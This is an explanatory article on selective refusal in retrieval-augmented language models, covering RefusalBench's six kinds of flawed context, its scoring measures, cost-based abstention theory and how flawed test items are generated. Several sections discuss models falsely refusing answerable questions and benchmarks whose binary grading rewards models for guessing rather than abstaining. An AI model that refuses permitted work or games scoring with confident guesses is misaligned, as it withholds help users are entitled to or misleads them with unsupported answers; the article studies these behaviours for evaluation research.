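# Selective refusal by retrieval-augmented language models when the retrieved documents are flawed

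## What selective refusal is and how it is scored

Selective refusal is the ability of a language model to answer a question when the documents it is given support an answer and to decline when they do not. The term comes from work on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents for a question and a language model answers from them. Many search assistants, company help desks and research tools work this way. A model can fail by answering when the documents are incomplete or contradict each other, or by declining to answer a question that the documents settle.

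A RAG system typically starts by turning the user's question into a search query. A retriever, the search component, then ranks the passages in a collection (a company's manuals, Wikipedia, the open web) and keeps the few that match best. Software places those passages in the model's input with the question and some instructions, and the model writes its reply. The retrieved text is called the context. What the model learned in training is called its parametric knowledge, after its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

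RAG is attractive because parametric knowledge goes out of date and carries no source, whereas a reader can look up the passage behind a RAG answer. However, the answer now depends on the search, and a retriever will often return its best matches even when they are poor. For example, someone who asks who runs a small company may get three passages about its products and none that names the chief executive. Context counts as flawed when the question and the context together do not permit a reliable answer, so the same passages would be fine for a question about the company's products.

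*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides a method for building tests of selective refusal, along with two test sets. Its instructions let the model apply inference, common sense and basic arithmetic to the passages but forbid outside knowledge. Even if the model learned the executive's name in training, giving it correctly from memory counts as a failure to refuse. This rule suits a test because the tester can read the context but not what the model remembers. It suits users less well, since someone who asks how many days a leap year has would rather hear "366" than that the passages do not give the number. Scores under this rule measure how well a model keeps to its documents, and a product that allows answers from memory would need a different marking scheme.

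### Evidence, harm and ignorance

Most public discussion of refusal concerns models that decline to help with something dangerous. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026; revised version, which appeared at a conference in March 2026) calls this compliance or safety refusal, where policy rules out a request because it is harmful or would infringe a copyright. The paper studies epistemic refusal, where the request is acceptable but the information is unreliable. A simple way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a better document would change the right response. If a model has refused to name a chief executive and the retriever then finds a page that gives the name, the model should answer, whereas no retrieved page makes it acceptable to help with a weapon.

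Both fields use the same terms for different things. *RefusalBench* by Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic (2026), a different benchmark of the same name, contains 141 biology prompts in 47 sets of three. Within each set, the framing of the task stays constant while the biological risk changes from benign through borderline to dual-use (work that could serve harmful as well as legitimate ends). The benchmark therefore isolates the effect of a request's danger and does not test the quality of evidence. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2026) uses "selective refusal" to mean the uneven performance of safety guardrails across demographic groups. A "refusal rate" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these fields it comes from.

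Two other research topics are easier to confuse with selective refusal, because they also concern what a model does when it lacks good grounds for an answer. Some tests ask questions that nobody can answer, such as those about future events or unsolved problems, to see whether a model recognises the limits of its parametric knowledge. Research on hallucination (the fabrication of facts) often attributes it to gaps in what the model learned. In selective refusal, as Muhamed and colleagues describe it, the defect is in the supplied documents, regardless of what the model knows.

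Faithfulness is the degree to which an answer sticks to the context. A faithful answer can still be a failure of selective refusal. If one passage gives a company's revenue as $10 million and another as $12 million, a model that reports $10 million and correctly cites the first passage is faithful to that passage but has missed the contradiction.

### Six kinds of flaw, and one that the six leave out

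Muhamed and colleagues divide flawed context into six kinds and give each its own refusal code, a fixed label that the model must return instead of an answer. The examples below are modeled on theirs.

| Kind of flaw | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The question or the context has several plausible readings | "What does the bat weigh?", where the context describes both a baseball bat and the animal |
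| Contradiction | The context contains facts that cannot both be true and that the answer depends on | One sentence puts revenue at $10 million, another at $12 million |
| Missing information | The fact that the answer needs is absent | "Who is the CEO?", where the context covers only the company's products |
| False premise | The question takes for granted something that the context does not bear out | "Why did the Mars division fail?", where the company has no Mars division |
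| Granularity mismatch | The evidence is relevant but at the wrong level of detail | "What is the average salary?", where the context gives the pay of two employees out of fifty |
| Epistemic mismatch | The question asks for an opinion or a prediction, and the context holds only facts | "Which painting is more beautiful?", where the context gives their dimensions |

Muhamed and colleagues use "missing information" only when the context doesn't address the matter, and "granularity mismatch" when the context has relevant material that no valid calculation can turn into the requested figure. The salary case is therefore a granularity mismatch, though many people would call it missing information because 48 salaries are missing. For a "false premise", their taxonomy requires the context to contradict the assumption behind the question, but the instructions the model receives require only that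 the context fail to support it. Under the second definition, a question about a Mars division could be either a false premise or missing information if the context never mentions one.

When several reasons fit, the model must give the one that comes first in the order set by the instructions: false premise, ambiguity, granularity mismatch, contradiction, epistemic mismatch, missing information. For example, a context that denies the Mars division exists also lacks any account of why the division failed, but only "false premise" earns credit. Missing information comes last, so it is correct only when no more specific reason applies. A seventh code, outside the ranking, covers any other defect.

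The threshold for ambiguity differs somewhat between the two test sets. Under the instructions for single-passage questions, the model should refuse when no single definitive answer is possible. The instructions for ten-passage questions add that it should refuse even if one reading seems more likely or has more supporting material, as long as the doubt prevents a confident answer. A model that picks the more likely reading can fail under that rule.

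Refusal is often not the most useful response. A competent analyst who found two revenue figures would report both and say where each came from. If "bat" could mean either the animal or the sports equipment, a person would ask which was meant. Muhamed and colleagues require the model to refuse with only a code and no explanation, and a second language model marks each response either as an attempt to answer or as one of the codes. A reply that said the sources disagree and gave both figures would probably be marked as an attempt to answer, and so as an error. This makes the marking less ambiguous, but it also means that the test covers only one narrow form of good behaviour, and an assistant with a low score may still handle conflicting sources well in practice.

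Misleading context, which fluently supports a wrong answer, falls outside the six kinds. One of the deliberately harmless items in the catalogue that Muhamed and colleagues publish shows how close it is to the flaws in the table. In that item, official records give Paris as the capital of France and a blog claims Lyon. The model should answer "Paris", because the records are clearly the more authoritative source. If the records were removed, none of the six codes would apply, because the question is clear and the blog answers it explicitly, with nothing in the context to contradict it. A model could still detect the error from its parametric knowledge, but the instructions forbid it to use any, so a model that followed them strictly would answer "Lyon".

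A careful reader with no outside knowledge could detect all six flaws from the question and context, but might not be able to detect a misleading document this way. A model could therefore recognise every flaw in the table and still repeat a false claim from an unreliable web page, so the scores don't show how well it handles misleading documents. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that a retriever can supply such documents in a full RAG system and that their method only partly simulates the effects.

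### The possible outcomes

Scoring starts with a label on each item (a question and its context) that records whether the context supports an answer. In the test sets that Muhamed and colleagues built by altering good documents, the answerable items also have a mild flaw that a competent reader can resolve. A false refusal on these items is often an overreaction to that flaw, and the false refusal rate could well be lower on clean documents.

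On an answerable item, the model can answer correctly, answer wrongly, or refuse (a false refusal). On an unanswerable item, it can refuse with the right reason, refuse with the wrong reason, or answer (a missed refusal). All missed refusals count the same, whether the answer is a lucky guess or a dangerous fabrication.

To judge whether answers to the single-passage questions were correct, Muhamed and colleagues had a language model, Claude-4-Sonnet, grade each one from 1 to 5 against reference answers, and they accepted a 4 or a 5. For the ten-passage questions, they used a stricter measure from the dataset behind those questions, the relevance-aware factuality score. It equals 1 only if the answer addresses what the user wanted and the relevant passages alone support every claim in it. A correct statement whose only support is in a passage marked as irrelevant scores 0.

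This section uses one invented example to illustrate all the measures. A model is given 100 items, of which 40 are answerable and 60 are not. On the answerable items, it gives 30 correct answers and 2 wrong ones and refuses 8 times. On the unanswerable items, it answers 15 times and refuses 45 times, giving the right reason in 27 of those refusals.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
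| Answer accuracy | correct answers ÷ answerable items | 30 ÷ 40 = 75% |
| False refusal rate | false refusals ÷ answerable items | 8 ÷ 40 = 20% |
| Missed refusal rate | missed refusals ÷ unanswerable items | 15 ÷ 60 = 25% |
| Detection F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall of refusals | about 0.80 |
| Category accuracy | refusals with the right reason ÷ warranted refusals | 27 ÷ 45 = 60% |
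| Refusal accuracy | refusals with the right reason ÷ unanswerable items | 27 ÷ 60 = 45% |
| Mean score | (answer accuracy + refusal accuracy) ÷ 2 | (75% + 45%) ÷ 2 = 60% |

Most misreadings of these rates come from their denominators. The false refusal rate is calculated over answerable items only and the missed refusal rate over unanswerable items only, so adding them does not give an overall error rate. Some charts instead show each of the six outcomes as a share of all responses. On such a chart, the 15 missed refusals appear as 15%, although the missed refusal rate is 25%.

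### Detection and the reason given

Detection covers only the decision to answer or refuse. Precision is the share of refusals that were warranted. The model refused 53 times, 45 of them correctly, so precision is 45 ÷ 53, or about 0.85. Recall is the share of unanswerable items that the model refused, 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.796. The harmonic mean is closer to the smaller of its two inputs, so perfect precision cannot make up for very low recall.

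A model can still get a high detection F1 by refusing everything. On the 100 invented items, a model that never answered would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.60, for an F1 of 0.75. That is only slightly below the 0.80 of a model that answered three quarters of the answerable items correctly. When most items are unanswerable, most refusals are correct by default. From the item counts that Muhamed and colleagues give, about two thirds of their single-passage set and 70% of their ten-passage set are unanswerable, so refusing everything would earn an F1 of about 0.80 on the single-passage set and 0.82 on the ten-passage set. An F1 of 0.8 on these sets is therefore evidence that a model can tell answerable from unanswerable items only if its false refusal rate is also low.

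Category accuracy measures categorisation, the choice of the correct reason for refusing. It is calculated only over the 45 warranted refusals and excludes the 15 flawed items that the model answered. A model that refused only two of the 60 flawed items, both times with the right reason, would therefore have a category accuracy of 100%.

Whether the reason deserves this much weight is debatable. Any refusal protects the user from a wrong answer, whatever code the model returned, and some of the boundaries between codes are unclear, as the salary case showed. But the right response to a refusal depends on its cause, so a wrong reason leads people to fix the wrong problem. If information is missing, the system can search again. If the question is ambiguous, the user has to rephrase it, because another search may only return more documents about both meanings of "bat".

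Refusal accuracy combines both skills by measuring the share of unanswerable items for which the model refused and gave the correct reason. It equals the share of unanswerable items that the model refused multiplied by category accuracy, which is 75% × 60% = 45% in the example. The model answered 25% of the unanswerable items, and for the other 30% it refused but gave the wrong reason. A reader who sees only the 45% may well conclude, wrongly, that the model answered the other 55%.

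The same 45% could also come from a model that answered 33 of the 60 flawed items and gave the right reason for all 27 of its refusals. That model gives more than twice as many unsupported answers as the first, but refusal accuracy alone does not distinguish the two. A model can also have low refusal accuracy while answering few flawed items. On the ten-passage set, Muhamed and colleagues report a refusal accuracy of 39.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answered just 6.0% of the unanswerable items. So a refusal accuracy below 50% does not mean that a model answered more than half of the flawed items. The missed refusal rate measures how many it answered. One chart in the paper describes refusal accuracy as "Correct category when refusing", which is the definition of category accuracy, but the plotted numbers follow the formula in the table above.

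### Single scores for the whole behaviour

A single score covering both kinds of item makes it easier to rank models. Muhamed and colleagues use the mean of answer accuracy and refusal accuracy as their main balanced measure. They call it the "Calibrated Refusal Score", although it does not use the model's stated confidence. A model that refuses everything scores badly because its answer accuracy is zero. But a model that never refused and answered every answerable item correctly would score 50%, only ten points below the example model, despite answering all 60 flawed items.

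They define two other composites. The hierarchical refusal score multiplies detection F1 by category accuracy, giving about 0.48 in the example, and does not measure answer quality. The hybrid score, used for the ten-passage set, weights the two halves by the number of items in each. With the invented figures it is 57%, the 30 correct answers plus the 27 fully correct refusals out of 100 items. The model that never refuses would score 40% instead of 50%, only because of the weights. Two studies that average the same behaviour differently can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders.

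Calibration is a separate property, the agreement between the confidence a model states and how often it is right. Muhamed and colleagues asked models to attach one of five levels to each response, from "very confident" (90 to 100% sure) down to "very uncertain" (below 30%). They then computed the expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{5} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\right|$$

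*b* runs over the five levels, *n_b* is the number of responses at a level, *N* is the total number of responses, acc_b is the share of responses at that level that were right, and conf_b is the midpoint of the level. An error of zero is perfect. Suppose the example model attached "very confident" to all 100 responses, and a refusal with the wrong reason counts as wrong. The model was right 57 times and the midpoint is 95%, so the error is 0.95 − 0.57 = 0.38. The error is 0.31 for its 47 answers alone and 0.44 for its 53 refusals.

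A low error can be misleading. If the model had given the middle confidence level, 50 to 70% sure, for all of the same 100 responses, its error would have dropped to 0.03. Its stated confidence would nearly match its average, but it would not help a user tell the 57 good responses from the 43 bad ones.

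## When refusing is the right choice, in theory

Whether to answer an uncertain question depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much a mistake costs. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *c* points. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* − (1 − *p*)*c*. Refusing scores 0, so answering is the better choice only when

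$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct answer gains (*c* = 1), the threshold is 0.5. At *c* = 4 it is 0.8, and at *c* = 0 any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than a refusal. The invented model from the previous section gave 47 answers, 30 of them correct, so it would score 30 − 17 = 13 at *c* = 1. At *c* = 4 it would score 30 − 68 = −38, which is worse than the 0 it would get by refusing all 100 items.

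RefusalBench counts any answer to a flawed context as an error, so *p* is the probability that the context is sound multiplied by the probability that the model answers correctly from a sound context. If the model answers correctly from 95% of sound contexts and *c* = 4, it should answer only when the context has more than an 84% chance of being sound.

Even an ideal model will therefore produce some false refusals. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of ten questions correctly. At *c* = 4, answering all ten would earn about 7 points and lose about 12, so the model should refuse them all, even though it would have answered about seven correctly. A high false refusal rate may therefore reflect a high penalty for mistakes.

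The rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow studied classifiers that may decline to classify, an ability now called the reject option, in work on character recognition in 1957 and on the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which a wrong label has a loss of 1, a right label has a loss of 0 and a rejection has a loss of *r*. Chow's rule is to reject when the most probable label has a probability of at most 1 − *r*. This is the same threshold on another scale. A correct answer scores 1 + *c* points more than a wrong one and 1 point more than a refusal, so *r* = 1/(1 + *c*) and 1 − *r* = *c*/(1 + *c*).

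Chow assumed that the classifier has the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites later work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs badly when the estimates are far off. For example, a model that estimates a 90% chance of being correct when the true chance is 60% will answer at *c* = 4 and lose an average of one point per answer.

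### Grading that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a preprint mostly by OpenAI researchers, applies this reasoning to the benchmarks that developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", which amounts to *c* = 0. The paper proves that guessing is optimal under this scoring. An abstention always scores 0, while at least one answer has some chance of matching the answer key and so has an expected score above 0. If two models know the same things but only one guesses when unsure, that one ranks higher.

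Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the same complaint about four others: MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K. Developers use scores like these to choose training methods and decide which models to release, which tends to favor models that guess. The proof does not establish this last step, which is a claim about how companies behave.

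The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds some evidence. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without documents, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. However, o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors. The researchers also had four frontier models answer each question twice and withhold the answer if the two attempts disagreed. This reduced errors in all four but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the improvement.

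Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, for instance by telling the model that a mistake loses 3 points and that it should answer only if it is more than 75% confident. They tried penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, and methods that compared two attempts now improved the score at every penalty. Without that comparison, however, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. A score below zero means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. Refusing every question would have scored higher, so telling these models the penalty was not enough to make them refuse when they should.

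Kalai and colleagues say that the argument also covers RAG, because binary grading still rewards a guess when the search fails to find a good answer. Tests of selective refusal give credit for refusing, but they can still reward some guessing. On the ten-passage set of RefusalBench, the hybrid score gives a point for a correct answer or for a refusal with the right reason. Suppose a model answers 90% of sound contexts correctly and gives the right reason for 60% of flawed ones. If the context is sound with probability *q*, answering earns 0.9*q* on average and refusing earns 0.6(1 − *q*). Answering has the higher expected score whenever *q* exceeds 0.4, so the model gains by answering some questions whose context is more likely flawed than sound.

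### What the incentives leave unexplained

The incentive argument predicts missed refusals but not false ones, because at *c* = 0 a model should never refuse, and one that declines an answerable question loses points on almost every benchmark in the survey. Safety training or a prompt that lists reasons for refusing could cause excess caution, but neither is part of the theory. Kalai and colleagues set out to explain confident falsehoods, and their examples are mostly questions that have an answer the model may not know. *I-CALM* (2026) treats these as a different problem from questions that are unanswerable or unsupported.

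Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the argument altogether. In their view, a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) continues patterns of text and has no internal way to tell whether a claim is true. It therefore has no basis for deciding when to abstain, they argue, so rewarding abstention cannot help. They propose an external program, the Licensing Oracle, which checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks answers that fail. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests.

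Their strongest claim, that a model can do nothing but produce an answer, is hard to reconcile with GPT-5-mini's frequent abstentions. They do allow that a model can learn "I don't know" as one more pattern of text, which leaves open whether it learns to use the pattern at the right time. In selective refusal, much of the evidence for that decision is in the input. For example, a model can detect that two sentences give different revenue figures without any access to the world. The objection is stronger for misleading documents, where the text contains no sign of the error. The Licensing Oracle would help there if its store covered the subject, but people often use RAG because no such store exists.

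*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes a position between the two, which seems more plausible. It argues that some errors have causes other than grading, and that grading that rewards confident answers adds to them.

Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* raises a different objection. It accepts that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucinations but objects to their effect on the user's experience. In the threshold rule, this amounts to objecting that a refusal should not score 0. If a refusal instead scores −*d* because it wastes the user's time, the threshold falls to (*c* − *d*)/(1 + *c*). At *c* = 4 and *d* = 1, it is 0.6 instead of 0.8. The right values differ between products. Kalai and colleagues similarly note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of an elevator.

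### A badly placed threshold or poor discrimination

A model can make too many errors because its cut-off for refusing is in the wrong place or because it is poor at telling sound contexts from flawed ones, an ability called discrimination. Suppose a model gives each context a suspicion score and refuses when the score is above the cut-off. Flawed contexts tend to score higher, but the two groups overlap. Suppose also that the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, and that with a cut-off halfway between the two peaks, the model refuses 10% of sound contexts and accepts 10% of flawed ones. The curves then determine how both error rates change as the cut-off moves.

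| Cut-off | False refusal rate | Missed refusal rate | Points lost per 1,000 queries, 5% flawed | Points lost per 1,000 queries, 70% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (refuses rarely) | 2% | 31% | 80 | 861 |
| Halfway | 10% | 10% | 115 | 310 |
| Low (refuses readily) | 18% | 5% | 180 | 194 |

The last two columns use *c* = 4 and the assumption that the model answers sound contexts correctly when it does not refuse. A false refusal then lowers the score by 1 point, and a missed refusal lowers it by 4. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Both decrease only if the model gets better at telling flawed contexts from sound ones, which would move the two curves further apart.

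A more cautious model is therefore not necessarily better at spotting flaws. Muhamed and colleagues report the two error rates separately, so readers can check for this trade-off. Conversely, *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) does not count answering fewer questions as a failure without also reporting the risk of error. Training can also move the threshold for abstaining. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), changing the reward for abstaining produced a trade-off between accuracy and avoiding wrong answers.

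### How often the context is flawed

The table also shows that the best cut-off depends on the base rate, the share of queries whose context is flawed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 queries (5%) have a flawed context and both error rates are 10%. The model correctly refuses 45 of those 50 but wrongly refuses 95 of the other 950. Only 45 of its 140 refusals (32%) are warranted, so a user who sees a refusal has good reason to suspect that the documents contained the answer.

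If 70% of the contexts were flawed, as in the ten-passage set of RefusalBench, the same model would make 630 warranted refusals and 30 false ones per 1,000 queries, so 95% of its refusals would be warranted. A developer who set the cut-off on a test set like that would choose the lowest of the three in the table, which is the worst of the three when only 5% of contexts are flawed. Better discrimination helps a great deal when 5% of contexts are flawed. If both error rates were 2%, the system would make 49 warranted refusals and 19 false ones per 1,000 queries, so 72% of its refusals would be warranted.

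The 5% is an assumption, and good figures for real traffic are hard to find. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 476 queries with search results for *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, and 18 of the queries (about 4%) had no relevant source. But they chose queries likely to produce conflicting results, and missing information is only one way a context can be flawed. A company's help desk with only a few manuals could have a far higher rate.

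### Alternatives to refusing

So far the model could only answer or refuse, but an assistant that writes prose has other options. Suppose the documents give revenue as $10 million and $12 million, and both figures are equally likely to be correct. At *c* = 4, stating one of them has an expected score of −1.5, while refusing scores 0. A reply that gives both figures with their sources makes no false claim about the documents, so it is better than a refusal if the user finds it at all useful.

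Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" do not cover every response, since a model can also signal uncertainty by hedging, leaving out details or asking questions. Their definition of an error leaves out ambiguity that only the user can resolve, such as when someone asks about phones but means land lines. Ambiguity is one of the six flaws in RefusalBench, so the incentive theory does not fully cover the behaviour the benchmark measures.

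For conflicting sources, Cattan and colleagues propose a specific response to each of five situations.

| What the sources contain | Expected response | Example of a query |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Answer directly, without raising doubts | When did the Titanic set sail? |
| Answers that differ but are compatible | Combine them, without presenting a debate | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? |
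| Conflicting opinions or research results | Summarise the different views neutrally | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? |
| Outdated information | Give the most recent answer and, optionally, mention the older ones | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? |
| Misinformation | Ignore the inaccurate source and answer from reliable ones | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? |

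None of the five responses is a refusal, whereas RefusalBench requires one for a contradiction that affects the answer. But RefusalBench also calls for an answer when a date or a more reliable source settles the matter, as in the case of the official records and the blog about France's capital. The two schemes differ when nothing in the context settles it, and there a neutral account of both sides would usually serve a reader better than a refusal code. However, a program that has to put one revenue figure in a spreadsheet cannot use a paragraph about the disagreement, while a refusal code can alert a person or trigger another search.

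Cattan and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 on the 458 queries that had relevant sources. With a standard prompt, the best of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in its thinking mode, gave the expected kind of response to 68.3% of the queries overall, but to only 36.2% of those involving conflicting opinions. When the prompt named the type of conflict, these figures rose to 89.3% and 87.9%. The model could evidently write a balanced summary but often failed to recognise when one was needed, although naming the type may also have hinted at the style the grader required.

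Asking the model to identify the type of conflict before answering raised the figure for conflicting opinions to 73.3%, but lowered the figure for sources that agreed from 78.4% to 74.7%. This looks like the trade-off between the two errors again, since the failures examined by hand included needless hedging when there was no conflict. But the fall is small, and the language model that graded the responses matched human judgement on only 89% of a sample of 100, so the fall could be noise.

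Their scheme omits clarifying questions because they wanted a single approach that would work for many kinds of conflict. Whether the model should ask one depends on *c*, the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose there is a 90% chance that someone who asks about a bat means the animal, and that having to answer a question first takes 0.3 points off the value of a correct answer. If the model can answer correctly once it knows which bat is meant, asking is worth 0.7. Answering at once is worth 0.8 at *c* = 1 and 0.5 at *c* = 4, so the model should ask only in the second case. When a request has several parts and the documents cover only some of them, the model can avoid this choice by giving a partial answer, such as the founding date with a note that the passages do not name the chief executive.

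Falling back on parametric knowledge is harder to judge because the scoring schemes score it differently. If the model answers the leap-year question from memory, the answer earns a point under Kalai and colleagues' scoring but counts as a missed refusal in RefusalBench. People who would welcome that answer might still not want a chief executive's name from memory, since the person may have left after the model's training ended and there is no passage to check. A model could give the name and say that it did not come from the documents, so the user could decide whether to rely on it, but neither scheme gives credit for that warning.

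## How a test set is generated by damaging good documents

To get labelled items for scoring refusals, Muhamed and colleagues start with questions whose documents contain the answer, then have language models damage the question or the documents in a specified way. Because the damage is deliberate, the tester knows which flaw each item has and roughly how serious it is. Having people judge real search results one by one is slow, and the rarer kinds of flaw might hardly turn up. However, Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that planted flaws may not resemble the messy flaws in real documents.

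The procedure produced both the single-passage set, RefusalBench-NQ, and the ten-passage set, RefusalBench-GaRAGe.

### The starting questions

The single-passage set starts from Natural Questions, a public collection of questions that people typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia passage. Muhamed and colleagues kept a question only if its passage contained an official short answer and every frontier model in their study answered it correctly. They then drew 100 of the remaining questions at random.

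The ten-passage set starts from GaRAGe, a dataset of questions with web passages and longer answers written by people. Muhamed and colleagues kept only questions that human checkers judged answerable, that were no more than moderately complex, and whose answers were unlikely to change by the next year. Leading models also had to have a perfect relevance-aware factuality score on these questions. The researchers drew 20 questions from each of five fields: science, health, finance, law and government, and business and industry. They gave each question up to five relevant passages and filled the remaining places with irrelevant ones.

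The test set keeps only questions that leading models could answer. Otherwise, a model could fail on a damaged item either because it mishandled the flaw or because the question was too hard from the start. If a model found the right date in the original passage but refuses after a harmless edit, the edit probably caused the refusal.

This reasoning is weaker for the smaller open models in the study, which did not have to pass the filter. It isn't certain for the frontier models either, because they ran at a temperature of 1.0, so a model can answer the same question differently on different attempts. The filter may also favour well-known facts, since questions that every leading model gets right are often ones they could answer without the passage. When an edit removes such a fact, the model has to refuse a question it may be able to answer from its training. A test built on obscure company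 manuals would depend less on this kind of refusal.

### Levers and intensities

Muhamed and colleagues call each written instruction for introducing a particular flaw a "lever". Their catalogue has 176 levers, about ten for each combination of the six kinds of flaw and three intensities. Domain experts wrote the logical condition behind each lever. Three language models then supplied examples, which went into the catalogue only if all three agreed on them, and a human expert checked the result.

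The kind of flaw determines what the lever changes. A false premise goes into the question, and a contradiction or a gap goes into the context. Ambiguity can go into either. The two kinds of mismatch depend on how the question and the context fit together.

Low-intensity levers produce mildly flawed items that a model should still answer. Medium-intensity levers produce clear flaws, and high-intensity levers produce severe ones that often involve a logical impossibility. The model should refuse in both cases. Three levers for contradiction show the progression.

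| Intensity | Lever | Question | Damaged context | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor Numeric Rounding | Is the lake larger than 90 km²? | The area is about 100 km², but official surveys list 98 km² | "Yes" |
| Medium | Dual-authoritative Dates | What is the year of the treaty? | An archive gives 1918, a history book 1919 | Refuse: contradiction |
| High | Order-of-Magnitude Numeric Clash | What was the company's revenue? | The company reported $2 billion, but a separate filing shows $20 million | Refuse: contradiction |

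Both figures for the lake are above 90, so the discrepancy does not affect the answer. If the question had asked for the exact area, the same passage would have been much closer to a real contradiction. The two treaty dates are only a year apart, but the question asks for the year, so the model cannot answer without choosing a source.

Intensity measures how severe a flaw is, and severe flaws are not always hard to notice. One high-intensity lever for missing information pairs a question about Brazil's exports with a passage about Italian Renaissance art, a mismatch that hardly anyone would overlook. A high-intensity lever for ambiguity produces the sentence "Anna told Beth that she should remind her that she was late" and then asks who was late. A reader has to work through the pronouns to see that there is no single answer. A rise in refusals from medium to high intensity can therefore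 mean different things for different flaws.

### The East India Company item

Muhamed and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about when the East India Company took control of India. In the original context, the company gained a foothold there in 1611. The answer key gives that date, which is only loosely correct because a foothold is not control. They apply Pure Homonymy Clash, a high-intensity lever for ambiguity. It requires a word with two meanings and a context that includes both, so that nobody can tell which meaning is intended in the question.

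In the damaged version, the question is now when "the company" took control of India, and the context has an extra sentence about the Dutch East India Company, which set up posts in India in the same period. The correct response is now the refusal code for ambiguity.

Both changes were needed to make "the company" in the question ambiguous between the two companies. Shortening the question alone would have left only one company in the context, and adding the Dutch company alone would have left the other company's name in the question.

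The sentence with the date is still there, so a model that searches the passage for a year will find 1611 and give the same answer as before. That answer now counts as a missed refusal. To get the item right, the model has to work out what "the company" refers to before it uses the date.

### Four models write and check the items

Muhamed and colleagues used four models to write the items: Anthropic's Claude-4-Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Amazon's Nova-Pro. Each model received the original question, context and answer, along with the levers for one kind of flaw at one intensity, and was told to apply exactly one lever and change nothing else. The original answer still had to follow from the context at low intensity, while medium and high intensity changes had to make a confident answer unreliable.

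This is harder with ten passages, because a model may still find the answer in one passage when another is damaged. For ambiguity, the generator was therefore instructed to damage the question itself or spread the ambiguity across the relevant passages, so that a tested model could not avoid it by relying on a clearer passage.

All four models then checked that every item, including the ones they had written, followed its lever, reached the right intensity and changed only the permitted part. They also judged whether a careful system would refuse for the intended reason, because a clumsy edit can introduce a second flaw. For example, an edit meant to create a contradiction might delete the answer, and "missing information" would then be a fair response. Muhamed and colleagues discarded any item that at least one of the four models rejected.

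The checking prompt included the intended response, so the verifiers were confirming a proposed label, which is easier than finding a flaw without help and makes agreement more likely. When Muhamed and colleagues later tested the same four models without the label, each answered some of the flawed items.

The verifiers differed greatly in how much they let through. The table gives the share of ten-passage items that passed.

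| Author of the item | Claude-4-Sonnet as verifier | DeepSeek-R1 as verifier | GPT-4o as verifier | Nova-Pro as verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 75.7% | 94.0% | 97.8% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.5% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o | 48.7% | 78.9% | 90.7% | 99.6% |
| Nova-Pro | 38.0% | 65.2% | 83.7% | 99.0% |

On average, the models passed 91.0% of their own items and 82.1% of other models' items. Muhamed and colleagues attribute these averages to the single-passage set, but the numbers match the ten-passage figures in the table. The single-passage averages are about 97% and 94%.

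They interpret the gap as bias in self-evaluation and report an especially large bias for Nova-Pro. Much of this apparent bias is probably just a difference in how strict the models are, as the last column suggests. Nova-Pro passed 99.0% of its own items, but it passed at least 99.6% of everyone else's, so it was lenient towards items from all four models. Claude-4-Sonnet looks self-critical in their analysis because it passed 75.7% of its own items while the others passed 97.3% of them, but it was far harsher on the items by GPT-4o and Nova-Pro.

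Requiring unanimity still helps because it gives the strictest verifier a veto. But Claude-4-Sonnet did most of the filtering on the ten-passage set and Nova-Pro did almost none, so four approvals are weaker evidence than they seem. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that the rule also cannot catch a mistake that all four models make.

They measured agreement between verifiers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

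$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

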